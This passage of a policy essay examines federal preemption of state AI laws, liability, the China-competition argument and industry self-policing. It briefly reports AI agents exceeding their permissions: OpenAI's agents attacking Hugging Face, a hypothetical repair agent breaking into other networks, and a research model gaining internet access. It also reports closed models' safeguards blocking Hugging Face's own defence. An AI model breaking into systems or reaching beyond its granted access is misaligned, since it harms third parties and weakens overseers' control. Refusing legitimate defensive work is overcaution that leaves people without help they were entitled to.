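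A federal replacement can also be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. A floor protects people in states that have done nothing, but developers would still face different rules in the stricter states. It therefore addresses Trahan's worry about zip codes better than a company's worry about compliance.

### Whether injured people could still sue

In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the word "requirements" in a preemption clause was enough to stop an ordinary accident suit. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), where the clause was worded differently, the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed. A boat's propeller had killed a woman, and her husband sued the manufacturer for not fitting a guard. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set a different boat safety standard. The Court allowed the suit partly because those words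 most naturally mean statutes and regulations, not the accident law that courts develop.

The moratorium the House passed in 2025 covered any state law or regulation that regulated AI. It listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states couldn't impose specifically on AI, but it made an exception for general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Negligence suits would therefore probably have survived, but a statute written specifically to help victims of AI, such as one barring the defense that a model acted autonomously, probably would not have.

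The June 2026 draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is clearer. It would override any state "law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but nothing in the clause "abridges or alters any remedy existing under the common law". In the hospital example, the families could still sue the developer for skipping the test.

That protection has limits. The federal car safety law preserved common-law claims, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court still barred a suit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with a federal rule that let carmakers choose among several restraints. A developer whose safety plan had satisfied federal auditors might try a similar argument. The draft could also block state statutes that impose strict liability for developing frontier models, such as the Future of Life Institute's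 model bill, even though a state judge could still call the activity abnormally dangerous.

The draft also creates one immunity, which would protect federally licensed auditors from suit when a catastrophic risk materialized in a model they had audited. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by an auditor's willful misconduct, which plaintiffs would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an auditor carelessly failed to notice the missing test in the hospital example, the families could sue only the developer, and they might recover little if it was bankrupt.

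### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill containing a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Bullock notes that it would have put essentially nothing in their place. The Senate's version made the pause a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' likenesses, but Blackburn abandoned it after critics said the exceptions were too weak.

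On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, but it shows that hardly any senator would defend the ban on its own. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November. They failed to get it into the annual defense bill.

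### Executive Order 14365

President Trump then tried to do by executive order what Congress had refused to enact. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) put the broadband money at stake at $21 billion.

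The order itself doesn't override any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains. The Constitution makes federal statutes, but not a president's policy preferences, superior to state law. The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but that argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The objection to the funding measures is that Congress gave states the broadband money without any condition about AI.

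The clearest result so far came in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The order singled out the act for supposedly making models produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the law in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker statute based mainly on notices to consumers (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The suits probably contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025, before Trump issued the order, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it.

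In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement also wouldn't bind a court. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a ruling before Congress acted.

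The order did not stop states from passing laws about frontier AI. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed the order. The order may have discouraged some legislators elsewhere, but this is hard to measure because there is no record of bills that were never filed.

### The Great American AI Act draft

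Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan released their 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, unlike the moratorium, give developers federal duties. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, would oversee the auditors, and its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year.

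Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI introduced so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He likes it mainly because federal agencies can write detailed rules. He says California cannot make a company put anything useful in its own framework, citing xAI's cursory one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these company frameworks. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, lets developers choose and pay their auditors but doesn't require a regulator to license them, so auditors may compete by being lenient.

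He objects to the words "specifically regulating", which appear in no existing preemption law. They are narrower than "relating to", but courts often look at a law's effect rather than its nominal subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, so California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A state law forbidding companies to offer children a sexualized chatbot might be struck down for the same reason if companies could obey it only by changing how they train the model.

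Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The sponsors describe the draft's scope much more narrowly. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists two California laws that the draft would preempt, one of them only in part. It says the draft would preserve state rules about deployed products and general laws, including those on child sexual abuse material. It also says that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

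Bullock may be too pessimistic about chatbot laws, because the draft expressly protects state rules about "offering, or use". But the Texas law is specifically about development, so the sponsors' assurance about general laws doesn't obviously cover it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) agrees that the line between development and deployment would be hard to draw. States would have to spend years in court finding out which of their laws were still valid.

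He worries even more about laws that states haven't written yet. The draft would block new state rules on development for three years, while models improve quickly, and he thinks Congress might leave an inadequate framework in place long after that. The sponsors defend the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. Part of the pressure on Congress would be the risk of losing the draft's own protections, because the audit requirement would also expire after three years. Developers would have up to a year to arrange the first audit, so Congress might get only about two years of audits before having to renew the requirement.

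The sponsors also say that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, so nobody would depend on one federal agency. But if the federal attorney general sued a developer over the same audit violations as a state, the state's case would have to stop until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to be lenient could therefore delay the state's case by filing a weak one of its own and settling it slowly.

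Bullock proposes that Congress override state law issue by issue. For example, it would remove state rules on catastrophic-risk reporting only where it replaced them with federal ones. The sponsors moved towards this in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would override state duties on only three subjects. In November, Trahan proposed making the Act a minimum standard that states could exceed.

### What California and New York require

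The patchwork argument depends on state laws differing enough to cause trouble. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York rewrote its RAISE Act in early 2026 to follow SB 53 closely. Both laws apply their main duties to developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds, and both define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The table compares both laws with the June federal draft, using the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

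| Duty of a large developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act | June 2026 federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
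| File ownership details with the state | No | At least every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | No |
| Hire outside auditors | No | No | Every six months |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Yes, including those who report dangers that break no law | Not in the Act | Yes, but only those who report violations of federal law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |

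A developer can obey both state laws at once. It can write one framework for both, and an incident report sent within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. Reports written that quickly may contain mistakes, but New York lets developers amend them. New York can also accept federal incident reports if the federal rules are at least as strict. The ownership filing is an extra burden, but it doesn't conflict with California law.

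The differences could grow, because New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the RAISE Act and might ask for a framework in a form that doesn't suit California. But the Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so no developer has yet had to comply with both states' laws.

The federal draft is stricter than the state laws in some respects. California's definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or bodily injury, which helps explain why OpenAI didn't have to report its July 2026 incident to the state. The draft's definition doesn't require either. But the draft protects whistleblowers less. An engineer who warned regulators about a danger that broke no law would have no federal protection, and might lose California's if a court held that Congress had overridden it.

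Serious conflicts are more likely between laws about how people use AI. Suppose one state requires chatbots to alert parents when a teenager mentions self-harm, and another forbids companies to disclose a teenager's conversations. A developer couldn't apply one policy nationwide, but it could adjust the chatbot's behaviour by state, as companies already adjust products by country. It couldn't train a single model differently for each state if the rules on training conflicted. The sponsors therefore had good reason to concentrate on development, even though existing state laws on development hardly conflict.

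### What the patchwork costs

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what it would cost to comply with several frontier AI laws. Supporters of preemption often use figures for privacy laws instead. The best known comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies. It estimated in 2022 that complying with other states' privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure assumes that all fifty states pass such laws, but fewer than half had by the end of 2025. Privacy laws also apply to a great many ordinary businesses, while the frontier laws apply to a handful of developers, most of which published safety frameworks before any state required them.

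The burden of complying with 50 state laws depends on the developer's revenue and on how much work it must repeat for each state. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year to meet the strictest state's law, plus $200,000 per state to check the rules and file the same documents in the other 49. The total is $14.8 million, about 3 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and 0.15 percent for one that takes in $10 billion. If every state instead required its own audit at $3 million each, the audits alone would cost $150 million, or 30 percent of the smaller developer's revenue.

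The patchwork argument is therefore weak as long as states accept the same documents, but it would become much stronger if each state demanded its own audit. States could avoid duplicate audits by recognizing one another's auditors, without help from Congress.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic approach the states

OpenAI has tried to reduce the patchwork by persuading states to adopt matching laws. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported the following spring, contained nearly the same provision.

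Matching state laws would give developers most of the benefits of a national standard without preemption. But states that copy one another also copy mistakes, and if other states had copied the Illinois bill, they could have adopted its immunity for careless developers too. SB 3444 would also have accepted compliance with another state's law. If several states accept any "similar" framework, a developer can pick the least demanding one, so how demanding the rules are in practice depends on how strictly officials interpret "similar".

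Anthropic has backed progressively stricter state laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025, calling it "far too blunt". The company endorsed SB 53 that September, supported the RAISE Act in December, and later backed the audits in Illinois's SB 315. Developers usually find it easiest to run one safety program for the whole country, so each stricter law can raise standards well beyond the state that passed it. Supporters of preemption dislike this approach because it lets a few state legislatures make national policy. Anthropic doesn't oppose preemption in principle, and its draft bill for Congress would override some state laws.

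Both companies ended up supporting SB 315, but they would probably disagree if a state wanted to go further than all the others, because OpenAI would have reason to object that the new law didn't match other states' laws.

### States as test beds

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory, trying experiments without risk to the rest of the country. State officials and safety advocates make the same argument for state AI laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. He objected that the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

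The draft is good evidence for this view, because Obernolte and Trahan took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Congress can also avoid problems that have appeared under state laws, such as cursory frameworks and a reporting threshold that is too high. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, officials will be able to compare reports due within 72 hours with reports due within 15 days. Virginia has ordered a study of licensed auditors before deciding whether to introduce them.

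But these experiments can't show which law prevents catastrophes, since a state could go decades without a catastrophe under good or bad rules. The risks extend beyond the one state Brandeis imagined, because rules about training affect the whole country. States also have far fewer technical experts than the federal government. Bullock makes this point about Illinois, and for that reason favours a strong federal law even though he opposes the draft's preemption clause.

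States have some reason not to wait for Congress. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen, and every other state had followed by 2018. Businesses asked Congress for a single national rule for much of that time, but Congress never passed a general one. Having to learn dozens of different deadlines and definitions was a real nuisance for businesses, but people in all fifty states found out when their data was stolen.

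## The argument that restraint would hand the lead to China

Many people who want light national rules also warn that if lawsuits or audits slow American developers, Chinese developers will overtake them and an authoritarian rival will control the most powerful AI.

The argument has four premises:

1. American leadership in AI matters for security.
2. The lead over China is narrow.
3. Liability or oversight would slow American companies materially.
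4. China would not slow down too.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the lead were ten years, a two-month delay would hardly matter, and if both countries slowed equally, the lead would stay the same. Even someone who accepts all four premises could support a rule that prevented something worse than losing part of the lead.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

OpenAI made the argument in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He cited R1, a model from China's DeepSeek, as evidence, though he judged it no better than several American models. He also said China would benefit from American state laws because they are easier to enforce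 against American companies than Chinese ones.

Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would help the federal government evaluate their models and receive classified intelligence about threats. Participants would also get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". His example was SB 1047, a bill that California's governor had already vetoed. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), he thought companies that joined should be able to skip "the state stuff" as part of their reward.

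The word "including" makes it unclear how much this request covered. If Congress had overridden only state safety regulations, the families in the hospital example could still have sued the careless developer for $600 million. They might have received nothing if Congress had granted broader liability protections. Lehane also wrote that developers should be held accountable when they don't follow clear technical standards, which suggests he didn't want complete immunity.

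He used competition with China to support other requests, including the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Other American developers also wanted to beat China, but Meyer (2025) reported that they had very different ideas about how to do it and about regulation.

### Officials and investors

Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance with it. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries and that its companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win.

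Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Roytburg writes that Trump and American venture capitalists cast China as the main villain in the AI race. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026).

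### What leadership would protect

The premise that leadership in AI matters for security is plausible. The first country to develop a model that is good at finding software flaws can repair its own systems before rivals have a similar tool, and can also spy on rivals' systems. But military strength depends on both the quality of a country's models and how well its armed forces use AI, and the same country may not lead in both.

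An American lead also doesn't protect against all the harm that weaker models can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. An attacker could do this whether or not an American company had a better model.

Lehane also wanted other countries to build on "democratic AI" rather than Chinese models. Their choice depends partly on price and availability, since a government may choose a free Chinese model over a slightly better American one that it has to rent.

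### Three months or a tenth

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

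The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, but it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer. It could also be shorter, because he didn't count closed Chinese models as challengers.

Other tests suggest a larger gap. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't see private test questions in advance, so the gap may be wider on those tests partly because some open-weight models were trained to do well on the public ones.

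The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from its cooling equipment, and the types of chips it held from sales records. They concluded that it had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate was about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, so even the top of the range for the Chinese site would be less than a tenth of that.

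The gap between the two countries is also wide in national totals, which are less likely to mislead than a comparison of two sites. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips. These figures rely on customs records, and smuggling makes those records less reliable. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

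The measures differ because a test score describes one finished model, while chips limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. A company that is catching up needs fewer experiments because it can read published research, skip approaches that have failed and train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. China can therefore stay a few months behind with far fewer chips, but to overtake the leaders it would have to find out for itself what works.

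The American companies also earn more. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that revenue brings in more investment, and that the prediction that China will surely catch up is too simple.

The lead is therefore narrow in finished models and wide in the resources for making new ones. The lead in models matters more to someone worried about hackers, since a hacker needs only one good model, while the lead in resources matters more to someone worried about which country will make the next breakthrough.

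Chip policy probably affects the US lead over China more than liability law does. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A government that wanted above all to preserve the lead could start by blocking such sales, without excusing any developer from paying damages.

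### What the rules would cost a leading developer

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, according to outside estimates, and leading developers spend much more now. If an outside audit cost $20 million a year, including staff time, that would be 0.4 percent of $5 billion. If progress were proportional to spending, the audit would slow the company's progress by about a day and a half a year.

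Lost time could matter more than money. An annual audit, like the one in Illinois's SB 315, doesn't delay a release. But suppose a government agency had to review every new model for 30 days before release. If a company kept training its next model during the review, each model would come out 30 days late, and a 93-day lead would shrink to 63 days but no further. If the company had to stop development during each review and released four models a year, it would lose 120 days every year, more than the whole lead. The premise that oversight would slow companies materially is therefore reasonable for strict licensing but not for disclosure rules or annual audits.

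The cost of liability depends on how dangerous the model is. A careful developer pays nothing under an accurate negligence rule. Under strict liability, the $20 billion developer in the earlier example expects to pay $20 million for its small chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A developer rich enough to pay for the entire disaster would expect to pay $1 billion, which is a fifth of the $5 billion research budget and could slow the developer considerably.

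But the developer would expect to pay $1 billion only because its model was expected to do $1 billion of harm. If courts assessed harm accurately, liability would slow the most dangerous projects most, so anyone who objects on competitive grounds has to argue that not slowing those projects is worth the risk to the public. Court errors are a separate problem, though studies of other industries offer little evidence that ordinary liability reduces research overall.

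The companies have sometimes thought a delay worthwhile. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg thinks this undercuts the industry's claim that it can't escape the race. However, a company can end a voluntary pause as soon as a rival gets close, while one required by law might continue.

### Chinese rules on AI

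China already regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also make the company responsible as the producer of the chatbot's content, whereas American courts are still deciding how far Section 230 applies.

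Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models under these rules. That is some evidence that a country can review chatbots before release and still compete, although nobody knows how much faster the developers would have moved without the reviews.

The rules are much less relevant to catastrophes. They mostly cover what chatbots tell the public, including political content that the party dislikes, and they don't apply to a model that a company never offers to the public. They also don't seem to have made developers strictly liable. In a ruling publicized in early 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court required a user to show that a chatbot's developer was at fault for a false answer, and the user lost.

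China may soon do more to regulate AI. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported that month in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. But such standards could range from paperwork requirements to a limit on training, and the announcement doesn't settle which kind China will choose.

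### The 2026 talks

The United States and China opened a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week, both governments announced, in nearly identical words, further talks and a channel for communicating about incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

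Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, but hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that AI development should always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on November 19, just after Washington tightened its limits on chip exports. The next day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

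None of these announcements commits China to delay a model or train a smaller one, so supporters of the competition argument are right that the United States can't count on China to match a slowdown. They go too far if they say that China would never accept limits, since it already imposes some and is negotiating over others. Chinese officials can also argue that restraint would hand the lead to the United States, and an American refusal to accept any restraint would make that argument more persuasive in Beijing.

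An agreement to slow down together would require each side to check what the other was doing. Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with something easy to agree on, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify that the others keep their commitments. Until such systems exist, either government could cheat on a promise to limit training.

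### Developers that American courts can't reach

Suppose a repair agent running on an open-weight Chinese model had attacked the hospital group's network. The families could sue the developer, but if it had no assets in the United States, they would probably collect nothing. An American developer facing the same claim would have to pay, and might raise its prices to cover the risk. Some customers would then switch to the Chinese model. So Lehane's complaint that American laws are easier to enforce against American companies is fair.

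The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an American agent to accept lawsuits. That would help against a company that sells its services in the United States, but would do little about a model that anyone can download. Congress could instead hold the business that deploys a foreign model liable when victims can't reach the developer through the courts. The business's insurer would then charge for that risk, which would reduce the Chinese model's price advantage. Immunity for American developers would also put them on equal terms with Chinese developers, but victims would go uncompensated in both cases.

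Excessive caution can also send customers to Chinese models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that it used an open model from China instead. A law that made developers pay for every misuse would probably lead to more such refusals. A negligence rule would have less of this effect, because a court could weigh the help defenders lost against the safeguard's benefits.

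### Losing the lead through an accident or theft

A country can also lose its lead by being careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades, though rising costs had already been reducing orders. An AI disaster could provoke a similar reaction, and officials acting in a hurry might write worse rules than they would have beforehand. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 because the government improvised with export controls.

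Theft is a more direct danger. A Chinese company that stole the parameters of the best American model would immediately have an equally good model, however far behind it had been. Rules requiring developers to protect their models from theft could therefore help preserve the lead, even if they slowed developers by a few weeks. Lehane himself proposed security requirements for American models in data centres abroad.

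### If progress feeds on itself

A short delay could matter more once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Suppose that an American developer's ability to do research doubles after eight months, then after another four, then two, then one. By month 15 it is 16 times its starting level. A Chinese developer following the same path three months behind has reached only 4 times the same starting level, so the American developer is four times as capable. If a safety review had delayed the American developer by one month, it would have reached only 8 times its starting level and been twice as capable as the Chinese developer. With steady growth, a month's delay would have reduced its lead much less.

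This is the best reason to worry about small delays, but it holds only if a Chinese developer can follow the same path. AI systems that do research need chips to run on and to conduct experiments, so a developer with a tenth of the computing power would probably fall further behind. Faster progress also makes poor security more damaging. If a thief copied the American model in month 15, the fourfold advantage would disappear, while the month's delay would only have halved it.

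## The argument that companies can police themselves

A government that fears losing its lead to China could avoid delays by leaving safety to the developers. President Trump favored this approach on September 29, 2026, after signing a safety accord with the heads of leading AI companies. He told reporters that the executives "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

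Opponents of outside supervision say that developers know their own models best, and that customers and investors already punish companies whose products fail. They add that officials lack the expertise to correct developers and could abuse a power to block releases for political ends. If all of this is true, supervision adds cost and risk without making anyone safer.

The largest developers themselves no longer make this argument in full. By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements. In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

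### Who understands the models

Developers do know far more about their models than officials. Their engineers have seen a model's failed tests and earlier versions, while an official sees mostly what the company publishes. In June 2026 the federal office that tests models had a budget of $15 million a year, roughly what OpenAI spent each day in 2024 on computing for research and training. Companies can also change their rules faster than legislators, whom Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in The Lord of the Rings.

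But this is a better argument for making developers share what they know than for letting them police themselves. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a co-founder of Fathom complains that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Fathom has a stake in this because it promotes independent verification, but developers do leave things out. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, to the European authorities, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Uncertainty about what the EU's rules cover may be part of the reason.

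A developer can also be unaware of what its own model does. In the hospital example, nobody at the company knew that the repair agent broke into other networks, because nobody had tested for it. An outsider who had seen competitors' tests might have asked the company to do so.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a company's expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model, and congressional investigators later found that it had withheld important information about the plane's flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

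### What reputation punishes

The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so companies have good reason to fear a disaster even without a regulator. An AI developer might lose even more, since its customers can often switch to a competitor's model within days.

However, customers mainly punish failures that hurt them. They will notice and leave if an agent deletes their files in one job out of a thousand. But if it does their work perfectly and breaks into a stranger's network in one job out of a million, they may never find out, and some who do will keep using it because it works well for them. The people most at risk from an engineered epidemic are not customers, so they can't put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere.

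Damage to a company's reputation also comes too late to prevent the first disaster. Fear of that damage can make executives cautious beforehand only if they expect a disaster, so it doesn't restrain overconfident ones.

### Why competitors hurry one another

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each could first spend two months on safety tests. If both run the tests, each earns $500 million. If only one does, it earns $200 million and its rival, which reaches the market first, earns $700 million. If neither does, each earns $450 million, because accidents drive some customers away.

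Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them, and each earns $50 million less than if both had tested. A law requiring both to test would leave them richer and the public safer. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it wouldn't follow if its competitor didn't have to.

An agreement between the companies might also work. Trump said of AI leaders' voluntary accord, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But in the two-company example, either company would gain $200 million by secretly breaking its promise, and competitors can't normally inspect each other's laboratories.

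Some companies have changed their safety policies with competitors in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready. Both changes may have been reasonable, since a pause by one company does little good if the others continue. But the limited effect of a lone pause is a reason for rules that bind all of them.

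### A power that officials could abuse

The worry about political abuse became more convincing in June 2026, when the administration forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. A president with unlimited power to block models could use it to punish a company for its political donations or demand that its chatbot praise him.

But the government did this under existing law, so refusing to pass an AI statute would leave the danger in place. A statute could reduce it by requiring written reasons, setting deadlines and letting a judge review the decision.

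### What the voluntary measures required

In 2023 companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only about half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model parameters from theft. Because a company might protect its models well and say little about it, the scores probably understate compliance, but the public cannot tell by how much.

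In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. IAPP's *A view from DC* described it as a pivot towards oversight, at least for national security. The order assigned tasks to federal agencies, but developers could decline a review. Amodei wanted it to go further and require tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

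The September accord asks more of the companies, including outside auditors and a board committee to review their findings. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But a company that ignored the accord would break no law by doing so, though it might break consumer law if it falsely told customers it was complying. The accord leaves room for something stronger, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

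OpenAI's training pause that month is better evidence for self-policing. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI gave up training time in a competitive market, though no law required it to. But the lack of a legal requirement also meant that OpenAI alone decided when the problem was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to resume, and that it could drop the new precautions whenever it chose.

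### Illinois makes audits compulsory

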